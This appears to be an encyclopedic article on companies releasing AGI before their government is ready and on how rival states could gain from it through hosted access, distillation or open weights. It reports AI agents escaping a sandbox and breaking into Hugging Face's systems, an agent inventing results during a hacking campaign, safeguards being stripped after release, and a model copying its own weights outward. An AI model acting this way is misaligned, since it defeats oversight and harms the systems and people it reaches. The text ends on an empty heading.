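# Premature Public Release of AGI by Companies and the Loss of a National Lead

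## What is the concern, and who has raised it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it. Several companies are trying to build it, and some writers on security worry that one of them could release such a system to the public before its own government recognises it as AGI. Rival states would then be able to use it almost as soon as the home state could, and the home state would lose any lead it had. Most of the literature and nearly all the relevant events concern the United States and China.

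Jim Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, described a version of this situation to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 March 2025. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its forthcoming model could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones, "at the touch of a button". He said such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. In Mitre's example, the company has announced its model but not yet released it, so the government still has some time to respond. The concern about premature release covers cases where that time runs out or the company makes no announcement at all.

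The testimony draws on a paper of the same title that Mitre wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd in February 2025. They describe five problems. AGI might suddenly yield a "wonder weapon", such as a cyber strike that leaves the enemy unable to strike back. It might shift the balance of power more slowly, in favour of the states that adopt it best. It might guide people without expertise through making dangerous weapons. It might act on its own, beyond human control. And the race to build it might destabilise relations between states even if the technology falls short of expectations, because governments act on what they believe a rival is about to have. None of the five is about a company's decision to release AGI, although that decision could worsen several of them.

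### The systems and the companies that build them

The systems nearest to AGI are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model's weights are the trained numbers that make it up, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Producing the weights takes a great deal of computing, data and skilled labour, but copying them is easy because a model is "just a large file of numbers on a server", as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). A company can publish that file for anyone to download. This is called an open-weight release, and nobody can undo it. Alternatively, the company can offer hosted access, where it keeps the weights on its servers and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. The company can cut off this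 access.

Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. Mitre's covers human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report built around eight scenarios, defines AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task humans can. A model could meet the looser definition well before the stricter one, so a company and a government might disagree in good faith about whether the same system is AGI. Some writers also discuss superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans in every field, and several of the strongest claims about national advantage are about superintelligence rather than AGI.

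Governments are used to controlling their most dangerous technology. The Manhattan Project was a government programme from the start, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, and no private firm has ever been allowed to develop a nuclear weapon. But AI is "not being developed by government", and Mitre said in a video that accompanies his testimony that this is one of the difficulties for officials.

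Money explains much of this. Pavel and colleagues cite a figure of $4.5 billion for one year of US government spending on AI. *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists investments of $100 billion by Amazon, $85 billion by Google and $72 billion by Meta. The figures cover different years, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Investors expect companies to earn such sums back from customers, and Pavel and colleagues warn that private firms may struggle to raise the capital for AGI if it brings no commercial benefit. These companies therefore normally put new models on sale and need a particular reason to hold one back.

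In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, makes the general point that firms' incentives will affect national interests, including a strategic advantage in AI. The historian Niall Ferguson describes two "barely controlled" races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A company might release a system to beat its competitors and thereby cause its country to lose the race with the other superpower.

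### The argument in five premises

The argument has no single founding text. Its parts come from writers with rather different worries, and the literature is still thin. In August 2026, CNAS judged in *Superpowers and AGI* that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China had received less rigorous attention than the technology itself. The combined argument has five premises.

1. A company, and not a state, reaches AGI first.
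2. The company's home state then has a lead over its rivals that is worth having.
3. A public release passes much of that lead to the rivals.
4. The company would release the system before the state had understood it or acted.
5. The state could prevent this at a bearable cost.

If any of the first four is false, there is no such loss to prevent. If only the fifth is false, the loss is real but the government has no good remedy.

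The least disputed of these claims, at least for the United States, is that a company will reach AGI first. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) starts from private American labs' belief that they are about to build superintelligence, and allows that they could be right. It also reports growing calls for the government to step in, including a formal recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project". If the government followed that advice, companies would no longer decide whether to release AGI. Pavel and colleagues imagine a similar scenario, "The New '90s", in which AI turns out to be much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of its development and decides against wide diffusion. Foreign rivals end up more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it.

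People disagree far more about the value of the lead. Mitre and Predd say only that AGI *might* give a significant first-mover advantage, a benefit from reaching a capability first. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter of his series, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the "dominance doctrine". In this doctrine, AI systems first become able to do most of the work of AI research. The pace of progress then depends on how good a country's best systems already are, so even a small gap widens by itself. The leader also uses its better systems for military research and can eventually disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. This argument depends on AI automating AI research and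 on the operators keeping control of their systems.

Some people doubt this concern, including some at the same institutions. Mitre's own testimony includes the historical finding that adopting a new technology well matters more than inventing it first. Pavel and colleagues concede that a "fast follower", a country that copies quickly, might get the benefits without ever leading. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, rejects the premise more thoroughly in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). He argues that countries race because they assume that a state can control the AGI it develops and that the society with the most AGI gains the most power. He thinks both assumptions are probably wrong. If he is right, no country would have a lead to lose, but AGI would still endanger everyone.

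The claim that release hands the lead to rivals is the most heavily borrowed part of the argument. It draws on Aschenbrenner's warning about theft. He writes that if China stole the weights of a model able to automate AI research, it could start automating its own research at once, even from far behind, and any American lead would vanish. An open-weight release would also give China the weights, so the same reasoning applies. It applies less well to hosted access, where a rival can query the model but never gets the weights. Aschenbrenner adds a qualification that applies to both theft and publication. In 2024 he thought a stolen GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods behind it, and he considered it more urgent to protect those methods than the weights.

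Aschenbrenner's historical example is about publishing. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret, for fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Most of them rebuffed him because secrecy went against the habits of open science, but in Aschenbrenner's telling it arrived "just in time". The episode also qualifies the contrast with the Manhattan Project, because before that government programme existed, scientists were deciding among themselves whether to publish their findings, which is fairly close to the position of an AI company today.

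Pavel and colleagues at RAND address release directly, noting that advanced models will probably spread if their owners choose to let them. In their scenario "The Wild Frontier", powerful models spread through open release, theft or low-cost imitation, and many states, companies and private groups end up running AGI. The United States and its adversaries both lose power to companies and to groups that no state controls, so rivals do not inherit the American position. In another scenario, American firms and agencies adopt AGI widely while the United States and its allies deny rivals chips and other inputs, and the American lead grows. These scenarios suggest that wide use at home can accompany a growing lead, provided that the spread to adversaries stays limited.

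Aguirre makes the bluntest statement about release, but his concern is the loss of human control, whichever country the system came from. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), a commentary for the online outlet AI Frontiers, he argues that once AGI is widely available, "whether by design or by breach", any guardrails on it are effectively gone. He points out that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in early 2024 that his company would build AGI and open-source it, and that representatives of the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a similar intention a year later. These statements don't establish what either company would do once it had AGI.

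The most detailed source for the claim that a company would act before its government did is a fictional scenario written for planners, in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024). In it, a company is about to publish the weights of a powerful model. Its scientists find that the model has dangerous biological capabilities, so its engineers add safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Some of the scientists warn that a new technique could remove the safeguards after release, but the executives side with the less worried scientists and publish. Within a few months somebody discovers a cheap way around the safeguards, and the model can then help people make biological weapons. Government officials have had several briefings on the general threat but have little idea how to intervene. The scenario shows how a premature release could happen but not how likely one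 is, and the harm comes from weapon-makers rather than a rival state.

The same paper is the clearest on prevention. Nobody can "unrelease" weights, so a government has to act beforehand. For models that pose credible national security risks, the paper suggests that a government could prohibit open release or make the developer show in advance that the risks are acceptably low. It would apply such rules only to a small subset of models to limit the burden. It is less clear whether the burden would stay bearable if the model were a company's most valuable product, given how much the American lead owes to private investment.

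Some who want to protect the lead put other concerns before public release. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, the AI developer Anthropic describes the task for the United States as largely one of not squandering its advantage, and stresses the danger of Chinese firms' access to American computing power. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND are less interested in the lead itself. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), they argue for avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and say plainly that their strategy is not a plan for winning the race.

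### Premature by what measure?

Here, a release is premature if the state is not ready for it, though the term usually means that the model is not yet safe. Wasil and colleagues divide readiness into three steps: officials have to receive the relevant information (detection), see that it matters and pass it to people with authority (escalation), and be able to do something effective in time (response). Each step can fail separately. Under the US reporting rules of 2024, for instance, a company that noticed a worrying capability outside a formal safety test had no duty to tell the government. A junior official who did hear of it might not know whom to call, and a senior one might not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security matter.

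Mitre also advises the government to have national security staff experiment with the technology, find military uses for it, and plan for surprises, including China getting ahead. RAND has begun to rehearse such surprises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants work through an AGI crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor.

A model whose safeguards work perfectly could still be premature in this sense if rivals put it to lawful and productive use while the home government was trying to understand it. Releasing a badly protected model that the government had tested, understood and planned for would instead be a more familiar kind of safety failure. One problem with this measure is that every release would be premature if the government never got ready, and it is hard to see why a company should wait indefinitely for officials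 who are not trying to catch up.

The same documents often discuss three related dangers. The first is that a rival steals a company's weights or methods. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* treats this theft, rather than the public models, as the real risk to the United States. The second is an accident, where a system escapes control or its weights leak without anyone deciding to release them. The third is that a criminal or terrorist uses a model to do harm, which is the same whichever country is ahead.

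## What would count as a public release of AGI?

Companies usually work with a model internally for months, then let government testers and selected customers try it, and then open it to paying users. Some also publish the weights. Each step gives outsiders a different kind of access, and a company can reverse only some of the steps. Whether a national lead is at risk therefore depends on how far the company has gone and on whether the model is AGI, which is harder to establish.

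### The steps from internal use to full publication

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through an API (a programming interface), downloadable, and fully open. One of its cases is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 in four sizes over nine months while OpenAI and outside partners studied the possible harms.

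*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Shevlane with the idea of structured access, in which developers offer a model only through an interface they control, so they can monitor how people use it and cut off their access. The paper also cites Seger and colleagues, who advised against unrestricted release of the most capable models and preferred staged or gated release.

Solaiman mainly weighed the danger of misuse against the danger of leaving a few large companies in sole control. She does not list rivalry between states among her considerations. The table below keeps roughly her order but adds a step for government access and separates strong safeguards from weak ones.

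| Step | Who can use the model | What leaves the company | Can the company take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Staff and the company's own automated systems | Nothing directly | Yes |
| Government access | Officials and government testers | Answers and test results | Yes, though officials keep what they learned |
| Restricted release | Vetted people and organisations | Answers | Access yes, answers no |
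| Public hosted access with strong safeguards | Anyone who signs up | Answers, except those the safeguards block | Access yes, answers no |
| Public hosted access with weak safeguards | Anyone who signs up | Nearly any answer, including dangerous ones | Access yes, answers no |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with enough computing power | The weights | No |
| Publication of the method | Nobody at first, then anyone able to train a model with it | Training code, settings and know-how | No |

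The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). At the time of that commentary, OpenAI also had a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and would not be released for months. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* gives a guess of three to nine months for the delay between a frontier capability existing and the public hearing of it, and predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would keep it secret for longer. If so, AGI would exist well before anyone had to decide whether to release it, and the home state would have some time to prepare if it knew.

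Government access can begin during this period. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests some models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the companies. This testing can be done without giving anyone outside the company a copy of the model.

A release counts as public here when people the company has not vetted can use the model, including anyone who simply buys a subscription. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly a restricted release can become public. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users and API developers would have it "over the coming days". A government that starts responding only at the restricted release may therefore have less than a week before the model is public.

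Astra was also at two steps at once. OpenAI reserved Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), while the version for everyone else refuses tasks such as writing code to exploit a security flaw. Asking whether Astra was public is therefore slightly too simple, because the public got only some of its abilities.

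A restricted release is also hard to contain. Solaiman notes that a company can't fully monitor whether approved users share their screens or passwords with others. The company can cancel a user's account, but it can't recall answers the user has already saved. A user who has collected enough answers may be able to train another model on them, a process called distillation.

Once the weights are public, the company also can no longer see how people use the model, and users can remove its safety controls. They still need computers to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) therefore distinguishes release from access, since an open-weight model that needs a great deal of computing power may remain out of reach for many researchers. This is much less of an obstacle to a state with large data centres, so it hinders academics and small firms more than the rivals this argument is about.

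A company can publish its method without its weights, or the reverse. Publishing the method doesn't fit neatly at the top of the ladder. On the day of publication, nobody outside the company has a working model, and anyone who wants one must find the data, chips and money to train it. But the method may also help people build later, better models, which is partly why Aschenbrenner thought it more urgent to protect methods than weights.

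### How would anyone know that the model was AGI?

Published definitions of AGI measure different things, so they give different dates. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester, puts the arrival of AGI in 2026 and says that Astra meets a definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier. It describes systems at this stage as effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which many people would not call general.

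*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses tests adapted from human psychology to score ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics and several kinds of memory. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and a model with that weakness can score at most 90 percent. A straight line through the two totals would reach 100 percent around the start of 2029, but two points are too few to establish a trend.

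Expert surveys give much later dates. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a median of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, with a 10 percent chance by 2027. The median for full automation of labour is 2116. The experts answered before the models of 2026 existed, so both estimates may be too late. Still, the 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that the estimates depend heavily on wording.

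The essay on training AGI in secret gives one of the strictest definitions of AGI, a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive job. If that standard is right, companies will probably release several models that other people call AGI before AGI exists. Each of those releases might shrink a national lead, even though no single one would count as the release of AGI.

Aguilera Briones applied the competing definitions to one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests or the efficiency of learning new skills did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results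 are provisional. Some of the evidence is already dated. The best entry in a 2025 competition scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports 95 percent for the new model, under different conditions.

Aguilera Briones worries more that whoever sets the definition also decides when somebody can announce AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft was once due to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI achieved AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a definition that was easier to measure, a system able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100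 billion.

In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. That arrangement seems to have lasted about six months. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) published an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison takes the phrase to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in force. If he is right, no panel remained to check what OpenAI's president said about Astra that September.

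A government could decide whether to act by looking at a model's particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or doing AI research, without first settling what counts as AGI. A rival gets the same use from a model whatever people call it, and agreement on the term would probably come only after the release.

### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

At the launch briefing for Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes him predicting that people will eventually date the creation of AGI to "about this time." It also reports that AI experts questioned the claim that OpenAI had reached AGI.

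Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize foundation, which made the benchmark, reports that humans can solve every game. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as whether the player finishes.

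ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model, 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness called the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests, as The Next Web explains in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. With these features, Astra scored 96.7 percent even at the setting for no reasoning effort.

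OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, but it gave only the higher score and mentioned its harness in a footnote. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone and noted that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, had used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels. But it added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", explaining that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra did not do.

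Astra's lower score, 62.7 percent, is the right one for comparing models. The Next Web notes that many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The increase from 7.8 to 62.7 percent is still enormous. The higher score is arguably a better guide to what people can do with Astra, because any developer can switch on the features that produced it. A government worried about rivals should probably pay more attention to the higher score, since a rival would use the best harness it could find.

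Other measures moved by very different amounts. In OpenAI's table, the score on Terminal-Bench Science, a science benchmark, rises from 22.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 64.6 percent for Astra. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Sol scores 60.9 and Astra 61.2. An official who followed only that index would have seen almost no change on the day of Brockman's announcement. The Next Web, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five metrics after publishing the launch page. One of them, Astra's rate of false statements on one test, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and then back to 4.2.

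### Why a model can become AGI after its release

Astra's two scores came from the same model on the same day. A similar gap can open up over months if somebody builds better tools for a model already on sale. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how this happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. With the official harness, the model scored 13.3 percent on the benchmark's public games. The harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It was also dropping the oldest moves from the model's view. OpenAI switched on one setting that retained the reasoning and another that summarised the history, and the score rose to 38.3 percent without any retraining. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent, so the two settings took Sol from about a quarter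 of the human average to about four-fifths of it.

Someone other than the developer can do the same. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The chip company NVIDIA then placed the model inside its own agent system, which has a lasting memory and a supervisor program that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. This system completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100. NVIDIA warns that the two scores come from different set-ups and so don't measure how much its system contributed. But they make it hard to treat a score for the model alone as the limit of what people can do with it.

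Tools like these supply things that a bare model lacks, such as memory between sessions, the means to run code, and a way to detect when it is repeating itself without making progress. Without them, a model might fall short of a definition of AGI on release day, then meet it six months later, with its weights unchanged, once someone adds the tools. That could be a customer or a foreign laboratory. The company can still limit or withdraw the model if it runs on the company's servers, but if the weights are public, anyone with a copy and the new tools has the stronger system.

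OpenAI planned such changes to Astra from the start. It launched the model with an experimental feature for keeping notes and searching earlier parts of a long coding job. It intended to make this feature the default within weeks and to relax some of the cyber safeguards over the same period. It is debatable whether saved notes would count as the long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues test for.

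Tools can improve a model's performance only so much. They probably help unusually well in games with fixed rules and immediate feedback, and may help less in ordinary office work. Still, a test on release day can show only the minimum that people will be able to do with a model.

### Four routes to an inadvertent release

A company could release AGI inadvertently because it had not recognised what the model could do. GPT-5.6 Sol is a mild example. Its low score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI's own staff, who had to look for an explanation. This did little harm because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics, so nobody thought it was weak. A developer with fewer other test results might have trusted the score and underestimated the model.

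A public release could also happen if safeguards that worked at launch failed later. OpenAI reports that experts who tested Astra without its production safeguards found that the model could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in hardened web browsers. The public version should refuse to do this. If someone found a reliable way around the refusals, the company would in effect have given that capability to every user without deciding to. If the company hosted the model, it could still repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, whereas the fictional company in Wasil and colleagues' scenario could do neither after publishing its weights.

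The weights themselves can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. In a better-known case, in February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the public forum 4chan. Solaiman had warned that same month that limiting a downloadable model to approved users is unreliable, because they can pass it on. Neither model was close to AGI, but the cases suggest that a restricted release of weights can become an open one within days.

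Access to a model can also leak. AI Frontiers' commentary recounts that in July 2025 a staff member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. This is less serious than losing the weights, because a company can shut off leaked access. But it suggests that giving more officials access to an unreleased model increases the risk that someone will expose it.

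The remaining route involves no technical failure. The company knows what its model can do, the safeguards hold and the weights stay secure, but nobody has considered how the launch would affect the country's position. The launch is deliberate, and only its strategic effect is inadvertent. From the outside, it would look like any other launch. OpenAI's launch page for Astra discusses cyber misuse and the model's obedience to its users at length but doesn't mention rival states, though a product announcement wouldn't be expected to, and OpenAI may have considered the question privately. A company is also badly placed to answer that question alone, because it can't see what a rival's programme is missing as well as an intelligence agency might.

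### Theft and escape

A country can lose its lead when a model is stolen, but theft is not a public release. Only the thief gains access, so the home country's firms and agencies get nothing in exchange. Theft can also happen much earlier than a release. AI Frontiers' commentary argues that a rival hoping to reach the frontier rather than follow it would need to steal models while they were still internal. Better security helps prevent such theft, but delaying a release does not, and it gives rivals more time to target the newest model.

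An agent that escapes from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, acts on outside systems, but outsiders can't use it, so a rival gains nothing new to work with. In July 2026 the public learned of one such escape, in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rival could, however, gain the use of a system that copied its own weights to an external server, a possibility that AI Frontiers' commentary raises. Anyone who found the copy could run it, and for a rival state the result would be the same as an accidental leak.

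## What would a rival state gain from a release?

A rival's gain depends largely on the form of the release. Even without access to the model, the rival learns that someone has built AGI. A release can also hurt the home state without helping any particular rival, because people may use the model to expose security flaws that the home state's spies were secretly using.

### Using the model through an account

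The easiest way for a rival to use a hosted model is to open an account. Its engineers could then have the model write software, analyse data or look for security flaws, just as domestic customers do. If the model were AGI, they could also ask it to help build a competing model.

State-sponsored hackers have already used a system weaker than AGI for cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic noticed in September 2025 and was highly confident the Chinese state had sponsored. The hackers used Anthropic's own coding agent to attack about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data, and people stepped in at only a few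 points. It also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the hackers had to check its work by hand. They gained mainly labour, since most of their tools were ordinary open-source ones.

Nearly everything the public knows about that campaign comes from Anthropic, which could see the traffic. A spy agency that works through a foreign company's servers reveals its targets and methods to the company, which can close the account or tell its own government. So a cautious state would probably not use an American service to design a warhead or plan an invasion.

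Identity checks are a weaker limit. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A company that can't separate foreign users from domestic ones is unlikely to identify a rival's engineers, especially if they are trying to hide.

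Safeguards can make a model refuse to break into a network, but they are much less effective against a rival state that makes ordinary requests. A request for code that simulates airflow looks much the same whether it comes from a missile designer or a car maker, and most of the economic value of AGI would come from such ordinary work.

Cyber operations have the best measurements of what a user could do with a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later saved version of the model completed it in 6 of 10. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which found that in eighteen months the best public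 models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated company attack to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65, and no public model had yet completed the attack.

These results probably overstate what an ordinary account holder could do. In a later AISI comparison, testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, and the simulated company was weakly defended. The NCSC also found that the models of early 2026 were noisy on a network and fairly easy to detect. But each attempt costs only £65, so an attacker can afford some failures.

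### Training another model on the answers

A rival can use distillation to keep some of a hosted model's ability after losing access to it. Its engineers send a large set of questions to the stronger model (the "teacher") and save the answers. They then train their own model (the "student") to produce the same answers.

The training works on tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model writes one at a time. The student sees a question and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program looks up the probability *p* that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote, and calculates a penalty:

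penalty = −ln(*p*)

If the student gave that token a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3, and at 0.5 it is about 0.7. The program adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves to the next token. Over millions of answers, the student gradually learns to write what the teacher would have written.

Distillation works well for skills that the saved answers demonstrate in full. DeepSeek's technical report on its R1 model (2025) describes training a medium-sized open model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, many of which included R1's reasoning. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a demanding school mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained the same open model by trial and error, without R1's answers. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could use all of its reasoning. American companies usually hide much of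 their models' reasoning from customers, partly to make this kind of copying harder.

Training a model on another model's answers works less well for questions that the engineers didn't think to ask. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the smaller models were about as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The smaller models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style more than its knowledge. Models trained this way today are much stronger, so the gap may be smaller now. But even a perfect imitation doesn't come with the methods that produced the original, and its makers may have to wait for a new model to imitate before they can improve it in the same way.

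Developers say that Chinese laboratories train their own models on answers from American ones on a large scale. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month. If a company released AGI on a hosted service, other laboratories might start training on its answers the next day.

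Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, and Anthropic has a reason to stress the threat because it supports strict controls on China. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of the benefit. At 2,000 tokens per answer, 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the text in a large model's main training run. But 16 million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, and a small amount of well-chosen material late in training can make a large difference.

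Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, gives some idea of the limits of distillation. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. On the 32-step network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished 1 attempt in 10, while the strongest closed models finished 6 or 7. On a separate set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Moonshot had not caught up on the hardest cyber tasks, whatever it learned from Claude. That may be partly because Claude refuses many requests of this kind, and a model can't be trained on answers Claude never gives. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation.

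### Running the downloaded weights

After an open-weight release, the developer cannot see or stop what a rival does with the model. The rival can train it further on secret data and study its internal workings. Having the weights also makes distillation more effective, because the rival can see the probability the model assigns to every possible token instead of only the token it outputs.

Kimi K3 is an example of the reverse case, because its Chinese developer planned to publish the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish. AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

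But the weights don't include the training data, the code that trained the model or the experience of the people who trained it. They also don't include the tools around the model, which can greatly improve its performance. The rival also needs chips, and the number it has limits how many copies of the model it can run at once.

A rough calculation shows the effect. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. If each takes up half a byte, the whole file is 1.4 terabytes. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 18 chips just to hold the weights. Suppose that it needs 32 in practice, to leave room for the work itself, and that one copy can handle 50 tasks at a time. Then:

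tasks at once = (number of chips ÷ 32) × 50

A rival with 100,000 spare chips could run about 156,000 tasks at once. To match the million programmers in Mitre's testimony, it would need 640,000 chips, assuming that one task does the work of one programmer. The figures of 32 and 50 are illustrative, and good engineers could improve on them several times over. Whatever the exact figures, if the home state has ten times as many chips of the same kind available, it gets ten times as many workers from the same file.

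This limit matters most for work that needs many copies, such as running an economy or trying thousands of research ideas in parallel. It matters much less in espionage, where one copy that finds one exploitable flaw may be enough. China could make much more use of a published AGI than a smaller state could, because the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. But any chips China used to run the American model would be unavailable for training its own.

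### Learning that it can be done

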